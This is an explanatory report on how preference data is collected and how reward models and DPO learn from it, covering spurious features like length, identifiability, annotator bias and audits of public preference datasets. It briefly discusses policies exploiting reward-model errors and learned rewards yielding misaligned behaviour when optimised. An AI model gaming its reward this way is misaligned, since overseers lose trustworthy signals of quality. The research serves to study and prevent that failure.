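# How the collection of preference data shapes what reward models learn

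## What is preference data, and how does a reward model learn from it?

Preference data records which of two responses to the same request a person, or sometimes another AI system, judged better. Companies that build language models use it in post-training, which is all the training after pretraining that shapes how a model behaves. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text from the web, but not which continuation would make a good answer. For much of what people ask a chatbot, nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so developers collect choices between answers instead. Choosing between two answers is often far easier than writing an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians.

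Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses those choices to train a model. An influential 2017 experiment applied it to agents playing Atari games. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the standard recipe for chatbots in 2022, and ChatGPT largely inherited its methods. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes that recipe in three steps. Developers first fine-tune the pretrained model on roughly 10,000 examples of instructions with good responses. They then collect comparisons (InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts) and train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. Finally, they adjust the language model, now called the policy, so that its responses to about 31,000 other prompts score well.

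### One pair and the choices behind it

Preference data is made up of preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a label marking which response the annotator preferred. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on many models. Asked who the South African president was, Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer.

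People had to make many choices before that label existed. The prompt could have come from a user's conversation or from a contractor with a list of topics to cover. The two responses came from different models, one much terser than the other. Laboratories more often use what practitioners call on-policy data, where the responses come from the model they are training or from closely related models. Someone also had to choose the annotator's interface and instructions. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter on how teams buy and manage preference data collection, describes five-point scales that allow a tie and eight-point scales that don't. Developers using the eight-point scale still reduced each answer to a win or loss before training.

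Probability theory gives a tidy way to separate these decisions. Write x for the prompt, y₁ and y₂ for the responses and ℓ for the label. Any dataset of preference pairs then factors as

p(x, y₁, y₂, ℓ) = p(x) · p(y₁, y₂ | x) · p(ℓ | x, y₁, y₂)

The first factor is the prompt distribution, which is what people ask about and how often. The second is the response distribution, which depends on the models that wrote the answers, the sampling settings and any filter applied before annotation. The third is the label distribution, which gives the chance that a judge picks each response and depends on who judges, under what instructions and conditions. A choice about how to collect data can affect any of the three, and changing one does not formally change the other two. For example, a team could keep the same annotators and guidelines, switch to a model that always writes 300 words, and end up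 with a dataset that contains no evidence about whether people like long answers.

### Fitting scores to choices

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model that already follows instructions and add a small layer that converts its internal representation of the prompt and response into a single number, r(x, y). No annotator ever supplied such a number, so training needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and takes the chance of one response beating another to be the logistic function of their score difference:

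P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If one response scores 1.0 higher than the other, the model predicts that the higher-scoring response wins 73% of the time, because σ(1.0) = 0.73. The same rule can convert a choice rate into a score gap. If annotators choose one response in 70% of comparisons, the gap that matches this rate is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and an even split gives a gap of zero.

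Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible. With y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the rejected one, the loss on a single pair is

L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

This loss is 0.69 when the gap is zero, 0.31 when the preferred response leads by 1.0, and 1.31 when it trails by 1.0. The loss is also steeper when the preferred response trails, with a slope of 0.73 compared with 0.27 when it leads, so pairs that the model ranks wrongly change it most.

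A single label can't show a 70% win rate, however, because it records only which response won. Training on that label alone would widen the gap between the two scores without limit. The scores stay at sensible values because the network shares its parameters across the whole dataset, so pairs with similar responses and opposite labels push the gap in opposite directions. (Developers also commonly train on the data only once, to avoid overfitting.) The reward model therefore estimates win rates by pooling similar pairs, and which pairs count as similar depends on the features the network learns.

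The Bradley–Terry model carries a strong assumption as well. Because gaps add, a 73% win for A over B and a 73% win for B over C commit it to an 88% win for A over C, whatever annotators would have chosen. Real judges need not be that consistent. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, worked out what the fit delivers when they are not. They proved that minimising the loss amounts to minimising an average mismatch between the true preference rate for each pair and the rate that the scores imply, with each pair weighted by how often the dataset compares it. (The mismatch is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.)

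In the factorisation, the labels set the targets, while the prompts and responses set the weights. If the network can represent scores that match every target, the weights don't affect the ideal solution. Otherwise the fit is a compromise that favours the most frequent pairs, so two teams with identical annotators could get different reward models just by comparing different pairs. Even when every target can be matched, the guarantee of Pukdee and colleagues covers only pairs that the comparison process can produce, whereas a reward model in use scores many responses that no annotator saw.

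### Why the scores have no zero

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding 100 to every score for the South African question would leave every predicted win rate unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states as a formal proposition that the shift can differ for each prompt. So if a trained network gives an answer about tax law a 2 and a poem a 4, the comparisons it learned from don't show that the poem is better.

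A high score also doesn't mean that an answer is good. Annotators often have to choose between two wrong answers or two right ones, and the label records only which one they thought was better.

The differences between two responses also determine which features a reward model can learn about from the pair. Liu and colleagues write the score as a weighted sum of features of the response, which makes fitting the reward model ordinary logistic regression on the differences in those features between the two responses. A feature with the same value in both responses cancels, so if both answers are equally polite, the pair carries no information about how to weight politeness.

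### Intended and spurious features

Unlike the other answer, GPT-4's answer about the president gave the right name, used full sentences and included a caveat. It was also longer, at 33 words against two. The label does not record which of these differences influenced the annotator's choice.

Suppose the reward model's fitted gap for this pair is 1.0. The gap could come entirely from correctness, entirely from length, or 0.6 from one and 0.4 from the other. The loss on this pair is 0.31 in every case.

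An intended feature is a property of responses that the developer wants rewarded, such as correctness. A spurious feature predicts the labels, but the developer does not want it rewarded for its own sake. Length is usually spurious because, although an accurate answer to a hard question may need many words, padding a bad answer does not improve it. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), a paper on removing spurious correlations, makes nearly the same distinction between "core" and "spurious" features and assumes for its analysis that the true preference depends only on the core ones.

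People do not always fit that assumption. Some annotators may simply like longer answers, but length would still be spurious under the definition used here, which depends on what the developer wants rewarded. Developers may also disagree about which features are spurious. One might regard GPT-4's caveat as honest and useful, while another might regard it as clutter.

Pairs in which the short answer is correct and the long one is not would let a reward model distinguish correctness from length. If a dataset has too few of these pairs, the model can learn to reward length as well as correctness.

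### From scores to behaviour

With a reward model in hand, developers train the policy to produce high-scoring responses. Left to chase the score alone, it may drift into odd text that exploits the reward model's mistakes. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model, here written π₀:

maximise: average reward − β · KL(π, π₀)

KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β is the weight on keeping the policy close to the starting model, so **a smaller β means stronger optimisation**. This report uses β in that sense from here on. Notation varies in the literature, and Liu and colleagues first write τ for this weight and later use β for an annotator's reliability.

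The objective has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) only makes the probabilities for each prompt sum to one. The optimised policy is the starting model with every response reweighted by exp(reward/β). If the starting model would produce two responses equally often and their scores differ by 1.0, the optimised policy produces the higher-scoring one 2.7 times as often at β = 1 and about 22,000 times as often at β = 0.1. Training only approximates this solution, but the formula shows how a modest difference in score can make the policy almost always produce one response rather than the other. Any constant added to all the scores for a prompt cancels against Z(x), so the scores' lack of a fixed zero point does no harm at this step.

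The same formula opens a shorter route. Solve it for the reward and you get β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley–Terry model discards such terms. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) used this to train the policy on preference pairs with no separate reward model. The method, known as DPO, minimises

L = −log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)) ] )

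This is the reward model's loss, with the score replaced by how much more probable the policy makes a response than it did at the start. At β = 0.1, matching a 70% win rate requires the policy to raise the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by a factor of about 4,800. Training a reward model that scores the two responses 0.85 apart, then optimising the policy perfectly against it at the same β, produces the same change in odds.

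A separate reward model can score new responses as the policy changes, whereas basic DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs. The original DPO paper left to later work the question of how well its policy generalises beyond those pairs. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that policies trained with DPO are generally worse than explicit reward models at scoring responses. Dropping the reward model also does not remove spurious features. *Selective Tie Learning* shows that core and spurious differences both enter the DPO loss, and either can lower it.

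### Preference rewards in late 2026

Preference data once supplied nearly all the reward in post-training, but some of it now comes from checkable rewards, which are computed by a program or from a known answer. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) describes a typical way of combining the two. During reinforcement learning, either a verifier or a reward model scores the responses to each task. A competitive-programming solution, for instance, earns 1 if it gets full credit on the problem's tests and 0 otherwise. Conversation has no such test, so NVIDIA also trains a specialised "alignment teacher", mainly by RLHF. It then trains Super, the larger of its two models, to imitate this teacher and others for reasoning, software tasks and vision. The alignment teacher handles 20% of the prompts in the first round of imitation and 30%, the largest share, in the second.

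*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) follows a similar plan, training separate experts in areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following with rewards suited to each field, then having a final model learn from all of them. Rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that an AI judge checks one at a time, fall between the two kinds of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) presents them as a way to extend reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks, and adds that developers may want to reward style or length even where a program can check the answer. Learned preferences therefore still shape the behaviour that can't be judged by correctness, which is also where tone, formatting and agreeableness most sway a judge.

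Outsiders know little about how the comparisons are collected, which Lambert calls one of the most opaque parts of the process. As of 2026, Lambert reports, no open model had been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to gather it, and nobody outside the laboratories knows what mix of human and AI judgements the latest models rely on. Cost and contracts are part of the reason. Lambert puts even a small order from a data vendor at around $500,000, delivered in weekly batches over about six weeks, and notes that vendors' default terms often forbid the buyer to release the results.

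Within these limits, published accounts vary a good deal in how much they disclose. For the alignment teacher, NVIDIA mentions "newly collected preference data" without describing the annotators or their instructions. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (March 2026) names its sources: the HelpSteer3 dataset, a subset of votes from the public comparison site Arena, and synthetic safety examples. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) gives the fullest account of the three. NVIDIA released the comparisons, including how strongly annotators preferred one response and their written reasons, named the vendor (Scale AI), and stated that three to five people judged each pair independently. It also disclosed that annotators leaned towards whichever response came second. The lean was similar in size to one in NVIDIA's earlier ratings, where the second response had the higher helpfulness score in 39.3% of tasks and the first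 in 33.9%.

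## Why does a reward model learn features nobody meant to reward?

When better answers tend to be longer, a reward model can use length to fit the labels, even if no annotator cares about length. Whether it still rewards length after enough data and training depends on what the annotators responded to and what information the model receives.

### When two features rise together

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) includes an example with five items but only three compared pairs. In one pair, the first item scores one unit higher than the second on both an intended feature and a spurious one. The items in the other two pairs don't differ on either feature. The true weights are 0.1 on the intended feature and 0 on the spurious one, but the labels depend only on the sum of the two weights. Weights of 0.05 and 0.05 would therefore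 fit equally well, and so would −1 and 1.1. Gradient descent starting with both weights at zero would give the features equal weight, because every update changes both weights by the same amount.

Statisticians call such weights unidentified, meaning that more comparisons of the same kind would never determine them. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that learned scores can be meaningfully compared only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that a learned reward may produce a useful policy and still be only partly identified.

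Real datasets usually contain some pairs in which one response has more of the first feature and the other has more of the second. These pairs provide most of the information about how much each feature contributes to the preferences. If the differences in the two features are jointly normal with mean zero and correlation ρ, such pairs make up a fraction 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π of the total.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, measured what happens as such pairs become rarer. They took responses from the UltraFeedback dataset, which come with scores for truthfulness and instruction-following, and labelled each pair by a fixed rule that gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight and instruction-following the rest. They then selected training sets of 15,000 pairs with different correlations between the two features. The reward model saw only the text and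 the labels. (The second column below comes from the formula, the others from the experiment.)

| Correlation in training | Pairs in which the features disagree | Accuracy on new pairs with the same correlation | Accuracy on pairs in which the features disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

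Accuracy fell by only 1.7 points on familiar pairs but by 6.7 points on pairs in which the features disagreed, so an ordinary held-out test would have missed most of the damage. The correlation between the features across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, well within the range that caused problems. Both features were meant to be rewarded, so the experiment shows that a reward model can give the wrong weights to good features, but a spurious feature with the same correlation would be just as hard to separate.

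Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe this drop as a statistical problem, because the model could still recover the rule with unlimited data. For a linear score, though, estimating either weight to a given precision takes about 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many pairs when the features have correlation ρ as when they are uncorrelated. It takes about 1.3 times as many pairs at a correlation of 0.5, five times as many at 0.9 and fifty times as many at 0.99.

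### What the comparisons must satisfy

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar borrow their framework from clinical trials. The treatment is a prompt with two responses, and the outcome is the annotator's label. Developers want to know what annotators would have chosen if they had seen different pairs, such as one containing the same answer without the padding.

Observed choices can answer that question under three assumptions. The recorded label must be the annotator's actual choice on that pair (consistency). What annotators would prefer must be independent of which pairs they see (unconfoundedness). Every possible pair must have some chance of appearing (positivity), which is infeasible for natural language. So Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace positivity with two weaker requirements: a limited set of features captures everything about the text that affects the choice, and every combination of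 those features can occur. Even these are hard to meet. Complete answers are usually long, for instance, so few are also concise.

Unconfoundedness can easily fail when the same users write the prompts and judge the answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and like such answers more than other people do. A reward model trained on everyone's choices can't learn from them how a layperson would judge the same text.

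To measure the effect, researchers used HH-RLHF, a dataset with one set of prompts labeled for helpfulness and another labeled for harmlessness. An augmented version adds mismatched pairs, in which each set has synthetic labels for the other set's criterion. The researchers trained three reward models that received the criterion as an input. When trained on the original pairs, the models scored between 64% and 68% on matching pairs but only about 54% on mismatched ones, close to guessing. When half the training prompts were mismatched, accuracy on mismatched pairs rose to between 60% and 64%.

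One of the three models had an extra training objective meant to remove information about the type of prompt. It scored three points higher than the basic model when 90% of the prompts matched, but did no better when all of them matched. The better architecture helped only when there were some mismatched examples to learn from.

Collecting comparisons from varied sources is another way to separate features. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) proves that a model can recover the reward-relevant factors if, among other conditions, the data come from environments that differ enough that any pattern involving the spurious factors occurs at different rates in at least two of them. A second dataset in which correct answers tend to be short would therefore help separate the features, but a larger sample of the first dataset would not.

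### The weights that training settles on

Moya and colleagues ask what happens when data are unlimited. They study DPO for a log-linear policy, in which the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of its features plus a constant for the prompt. Write Δ for the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one, and θ for the change in the weights since training began. The prompt's constant cancels, and the loss on one pair becomes

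L = −log σ(β θ·Δ)

With β = 1 and starting weights of zero, this is also the loss of a linear reward model, so the results below apply to both. The gradient for one pair is

∇L = −β (1 − σ(β θ·Δ)) Δ

For small score gaps, 1 − σ(z) is close to 1/2 − z/4. The error stays below 0.02 while z is between −1 and 1, and reaches 0.12 at ±2. Substituting this and averaging over all pairs gives

∇L ≈ −(β/2) μ + (β²/4) Σθ, with μ = E[Δ] and Σ = E[ΔΔᵀ]

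Training settles where the gradient is zero, so

**Σθ = (2/β) μ**

The vector μ contains the winners' average lead on each feature. The matrix Σ contains the average squares and products of the differences Δ. Reversing a label flips the sign of Δ but leaves ΔΔᵀ unchanged, so Σ depends only on the prompts and responses. The annotators therefore affect the weights only through μ. A smaller β makes every weight larger by the same factor.

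With one intended feature c and one spurious feature s, the solution for the spurious weight is

θ_s = (2/β) · (Σ_cc μ_s − Σ_cs μ_c) / (Σ_cc Σ_ss − Σ_cs²)

Moya and colleagues identify two channels in this expression. The term with μ_s is mean bias, which is present whenever winners have more of the spurious feature on average. The term with μ_c is correlation leakage, which requires the two features to be correlated. Because of the minus sign, leakage between positively correlated features lowers the spurious weight and counteracts mean bias. Their description of leakage as weight meant for intended features ending up on spurious ones is therefore misleading in that case.

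By their theorem, the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero if either μ_s or Σ_cs is nonzero. They define "generically" in a footnote as excluding a set of cases with measure zero, meaning a set that a randomly chosen case would almost never fall in.

### A case where the theorem's exception matters

Take quality as the intended feature and length as the spurious one. Let β = 1, and let the differences between the first and second response have unit variance and a correlation of 0.5. With the responses in random order, those differences average zero, so Σ has ones on its diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. The winners' average leads then determine the weights:

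| Winners' average lead in quality | Winners' average lead in length | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.33 | −0.67 |

A response that leads by one unit in quality leads by half a unit in length on average. When winners lead by 0.25 in length, their quality alone explains the lead, so length gets no weight even though both of the theorem's conditions hold. When winners lead by 0.4, quality explains only part of the lead, and the model rewards length. When winners are better but have no lead in length, the best explanation is that annotators marked long answers down.

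In general the spurious weight vanishes when μ_s = (Σ_cs/Σ_cc) μ_c. On a graph of possible values of μ, this condition is a line, and a point chosen at random almost certainly misses it. But annotators don't choose μ at random. Suppose their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with weight w on quality and none on length. Under the same approximation, the winners' average leads are

μ_c = w Σ_cc / 2 and μ_s = w Σ_cs / 2

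These values lie on the line for every w, and w = 1 gives the leads of 0.5 and 0.25. The zero doesn't depend on the approximation either, because weights of w and 0 reproduce every win rate exactly and so minimise the full loss. No other weights minimise it as long as Σ is invertible. This is a special case of what Pukdee and colleagues proved about models that can match every target.

The exception matters because the paper's own assumptions seem to describe it. Moya and colleagues assume that changing a spurious feature leaves human preferences unchanged, set the true spurious weights to zero, and write that the failure appears "even without objective misspecification". If annotators also follow the Bradley–Terry model and the policy can represent the intended features, the learned spurious weight is zero. Moya and colleagues note that their theory needs only the statistics of the feature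 differences, whatever the annotator model. That is true of the algebra, but it takes μ as given and does not specify what kind of annotator would produce it.

### Where a spurious weight comes from

A spurious weight therefore survives only if some condition of the ideal case fails. The simplest possibility is that annotators respond to the feature itself. Annotators who gave length half as much weight as quality would produce the weights of 0.8 and 0.4. If two responses were equally good and one was a unit longer, they would choose the longer one about 60% of the time. A reward model that learns these weights matches its annotators' preferences, even though the developer wanted something else. In the main linear experiments of Moya and colleagues, the simulated annotator's choices likewise depend on all the features, including the spurious ones.

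Second, annotators may respond to quality that the model cannot measure. If the annotators still care only about quality but the model has no measure of it, length gets a weight of 0.5 because it is the only available clue. If the model instead has a measure of quality whose error is as large as the real variation, that measure gets a weight of 0.43 and length gets 0.29. Similarly, a reward model that can't check whether a proof is valid may learn to reward length if valid proofs tend to be longer.

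In a neural-network experiment by Moya and colleagues, a hidden quality score determined the labels. Each intended feature was a very noisy measure of that score, while one spurious "shortcut" feature tracked it almost perfectly, so relying on the shortcut was the best way to predict the labels. When the researchers reversed the spurious correlations, the network chose the better option only about 25% of the time, and increasing the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs did not help. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) had already identified unobservable causes of preference as an open problem.

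The model may also reward length because it fits the data poorly. The first step of training moves the weights in proportion to μ, so it raises the weight on length whenever winners are longer. When annotators care only about quality, the approximate gradient raises the weight on length to 0.19, at which point the weight on quality is 0.62, and then brings the weight on length back to zero. Training usually makes a single pass over the data, so it may stop while some weight on length remains. Strong regularisation also leaves some weight on length, because it favours spreading weight over correlated features.

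In one simulation, Moya and colleagues used labels that depended only on intended features. The weights on spurious features rose, overshot and then drifted down, but were still above the predicted values after 15,000 steps. Moya and colleagues attribute this to score gaps too large for the approximation, but unfinished training would produce the same pattern. Their hotel-recommendation experiment also used labels based only on true quality, but the spurious features had a 0.99 correlation with quality, so very few pairs could distinguish them from it.

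### What more data can fix

Spurious weight does no harm while the correlation behind it holds. Moya and colleagues analyse what happens when a model trained on one distribution of pairs, P, meets another, Q. Let θ̂ be the weights learned from n pairs, θ_P the weights that unlimited data from P would give, and θ_Q the best weights for Q. With J_Q for the average log-likelihood of the preferences in Q, the loss from using θ̂ splits into two parts:

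J_Q(θ_Q) − J_Q(θ̂) = [J_Q(θ_Q) − J_Q(θ_P)] + [J_Q(θ_P) − J_Q(θ̂)]

The first bracket is the shift term, which compares two ideal sets of weights and does not involve n. The second is the estimation term, which comes from having a finite sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimation term is at most

G Γ + κ Γ²/2, where Γ = 2β √(2(d + log(1/δ))/n) + B √λ

Here d is the number of features, B limits the size of the weights and λ is the strength of regularisation. G measures how steeply performance on Q changes around θ_P, and κ limits how much more sharply the loss can curve on Q than on P. Quadrupling the number of pairs halves the first part of Γ. The second part, the bias from regularisation, shrinks only if λ does.

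The shift term depends on the spurious weight. If the intended features behave the same way in both distributions, moving from P to Q changes the average log-likelihood at θ_P by roughly (β/2) θ_s (μ_s^Q − μ_s^P). For the model with weights of 0.8 and 0.4, preferred responses outscore rejected ones by 0.56 on average in training. If better responses stop being longer, this margin falls to 0.40 and the average log-likelihood drops by about 0.08. If they become shorter by as much as they used to be longer, the margin falls to 0.24 and the average log-likelihood drops by about 0.16. For a model with no weight on length, the average log-likelihood would not drop in either case.

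Moya and colleagues call the shift term irreducible, meaning that more data from P won't remove it, though other kinds of data can, including the equal-quality pairs with random labels that they propose adding. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar can treat a similar failure as fixable with more data because their simulated labels followed the intended features exactly, so the failure was mostly due to estimation error.

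The split is less clean in one of the linear experiments than in the theory. The labels depended only on intended features, and the spurious features had a 0.75 correlation with them but changed sign at test time. Accuracy on the changed pairs stayed just below chance even with 50,000 training pairs. The fit limited the overall size of the weights, which can leave some weight on spurious features. But in the two-feature case, that limit alone cannot push accuracy below 50%, so it probably isn't the whole explanation.

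Reinforcement learning can by itself shift the distribution of answers, because a policy that gets more reward for long answers writes more of them. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* found that learned rewards could appear close to the true reward on the training data and still produce misaligned behaviour when a policy optimised them.

### Random noise and systematic bias

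The effect of annotators' mistakes on a reward model depends on whether the mistakes correlate with a feature. Suppose that annotators who care only about quality stop reading in a fifth of comparisons. If they choose at random in those cases, the learned weights on quality and length go from 1 and 0 to 0.8 and 0. If they pick the longer response instead, the weights become 0.8 and 0.32 (assuming that feature differences are normally distributed), so the model learns to reward length.

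More data averages out the random error from coin tosses. The estimated weight on length would typically differ from zero by about 0.07 with 1,000 pairs and by about 0.007 with 100,000. The weight on quality stays at 0.8 because coin tosses pull every win rate towards an even split, but the model still ranks responses by quality alone. If annotators pick the longer response instead of tossing a coin, more data only gives a more precise estimate of the weight on length, which is 0.32.

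These error figures assume independent comparisons, but real projects often choose new comparisons based on earlier ones and use annotators who differ from each other. Liu and colleagues describe finding valid measures of uncertainty under these conditions as a largely open problem. Noise is also harmful in small datasets. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* reports that noisy preferences made poor generalisation worse.

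Some systematic habits still act like noise. If the responses appear in random order, a bias towards the second one, like the bias NVIDIA reported, is unrelated to length or quality, so it weakens the signal without favouring a feature. Asking five people instead of one reduces random error but does not correct a habit they share. If all five skim and choose the longer answer, their agreement will make the label look reliable.

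Limited attention tends to produce harmful, systematic errors. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) argues that people with little time rely on what is easy to check, such as fluency, length, format and confidence, and can miss properties that take effort to verify. According to the paper, this "is not random noise around a fixed reward". It finds that uniform attention would only rescale the reward, but that when attention varies, there may be no single score that reproduces people's choices, however many labels the dataset has.

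## What do widely used preference datasets contain?

How strongly a reward model rewards a spurious feature depends largely on how often the two responses in a pair differ on that feature, and on how often the response with more of it is chosen. Researchers can count both in a finished dataset if they know which features to look for. Many earlier audits tested only for features that researchers already suspected, such as length or agreement with the user, so they could not find others. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) instead derived its list of features from the responses, and compared seven public datasets.

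On LMArena, visitors put their own questions to two models and vote for the better answer. HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment contain choices by recruited annotators. The Reddit dataset pairs comments on the same post and uses upvotes as the preference judgement. PKU-SafeRLHF focuses on safety, and Tulu 3 is a mixture assembled to train an open model. Most of the analysis covers the first five datasets.

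Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding, because correctness may dominate those labels and their method is unlikely to detect it. They also kept only English conversations, which excludes about two-thirds of Community Alignment. Their results therefore describe only subjective conversation in English.

### How the method finds features

The method starts with embeddings, which are lists of numbers (1,536 of them here) that represent the meaning of a text. Movva and colleagues embedded both responses in each pair, without the prompt, and subtracted one embedding from the other. The result captures how the responses differ, but its individual numbers have no clear meaning.

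To get readable features, they trained a separate sparse autoencoder on these differences for each dataset. An autoencoder is a network that encodes its input and then reconstructs it from that code. A sparse one may use only a few of its features for each input. Each autoencoder had 32 features and used about four per pair, so it reconstructs its input best when each feature captures a contrast that recurs in many pairs, such as one response using emojis while the other doesn't. A feature's value is positive if the first response has more of the property and negative if the second does.

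The choice of 32 features is a compromise. Larger autoencoders mostly produced redundant features and predicted the labels no better, but they found more distinct features. On Community Alignment, 72 of 128 features were distinct and had a reliable description, compared with 24 of 32 in the smaller autoencoder.

GPT-5 wrote the descriptions. For each feature, it read five pairs with especially large values and described what set the responses apart, then repeated this four times with other examples. A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, checked each description on 300 new pairs by judging which response the description fitted better. Movva and colleagues kept the description for which these judgments correlated best with the feature's values, and dropped the feature if that correlation was not statistically significant. On average they kept 19.6 of the 32 features, compared with 4.9 when they replaced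 the autoencoder with principal components, a standard way of summarising variation. The average correlation for the autoencoder's features was 0.33, so a description is a rough guide to what its feature responds to.

The annotators' choices enter only at the last step, a logistic regression for each feature:

P(first response wins) = σ(a + b·z + c·ℓ)

Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and the regression estimates a, b and c. Movva and colleagues convert the result into a change in win rate. This is how much more often the first response wins when it has the feature than when the other response has it, with length held constant. Because they shuffled the order of the responses, the change splits evenly around 50%. A change of −30 points means the response with the feature wins about 35% of the time and the other about 65%, which corresponds to a Bradley–Terry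 score gap of 0.62.

### How much of the choices the features explain

To see how much the features miss, Movva and colleagues used them to predict the labels and compared their accuracy with that of a reward model fine-tuned from Llama 3.2 3B. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a predictor gives the first response a higher probability of winning in a random pair where it won than in a random pair where it lost. Guessing gives 0.5. Across five datasets, the features had an average AUC of 0.672 and the reward model 0.766.

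| Dataset | AUC of the reward model | AUC of the features | Share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.716 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.587 | 30% |

The features predict LMArena votes almost as well as the reward model does. On HH-RLHF they miss most of what the reward model learned, so the method can find some preferences there, but its list is far from complete. Part of the gap probably comes from leaving out the prompt. When Movva and colleagues let a predictor combine information from the prompt and the response, its AUC on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674, although the average gain across datasets was less than 0.01.

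Some Community Alignment annotators also explained their choices in writing, and the researchers used these explanations as a separate check. In 5,000 pairs, 60.4% of the explanations mentioned at least one of the four features active for that pair, while 33.3% mentioned at least one of four inactive features picked at random. The check ignored direction, so a complaint about lists counted as a match for a feature about lists even if the regression had found that annotators liked them. The result suggests that annotators noticed these features, but it doesn't confirm the estimated effects.

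### What a dataset can measure

A measurable preference is a feature that differs between the two responses often enough for the data to show whether annotators favor or disfavor it. An expressed preference is a measurable one that also predicts which response annotators chose.

PRISM and Community Alignment differ widely in what they measure. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,500 people born in 75 countries were recruited to talk to 21 models. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in five countries. Movva and colleagues note that both projects gave annotators the same instruction, to talk to the model about something that mattered to them or represented their values.

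In PRISM, one response might give substantive information about abortion or religion while the other declined to answer, or one might take a side while the other stayed neutral. In Community Alignment, both responses usually engaged with the question but recommended different things. For example, one might suggest luxury and the other thrift, or one might offer practical steps and the other a spiritual reflection. PRISM can therefore show whether people like a model that avoids controversial questions, while Community Alignment is better suited to showing which values people like in an answer.

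Movva and colleagues think the likely cause is that PRISM sampled its responses independently from many models, while Community Alignment asked one model for a set of deliberately different answers. This explanation fits the contrast over refusals, because Kirk and colleagues chose models with different degrees of built-in safeguards. But the prompts also differed. The shared instruction covered only two of the six conversations that each PRISM participant was asked to hold. Two more were meant to be about something controversial, and two could be about anything. Community Alignment also used preset prompts. These differences probably account partly for PRISM's features about abortion and Israel–Palestine.

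The PRISM models also had instructions to keep responses to 50 words or fewer, partly so that length would not sway the ratings. As a result, response length varies less in the dataset.

Finding measurable preferences requires no labels, so a developer could generate the responses, run the first two steps of the method, and check whether the responses ever differ on the feature of interest before paying anyone to compare them.

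### What annotators preferred

The table below gives some of the expressed preferences that Movva and colleagues report. (Markdown is a simple way of marking up headings, lists and bold text.)

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate, in points | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses Markdown formatting | +19 | 45% |
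| LMArena | Avoids sexual descriptions or roleplay | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Gives direct, practical suggestions | +36 | 24% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |

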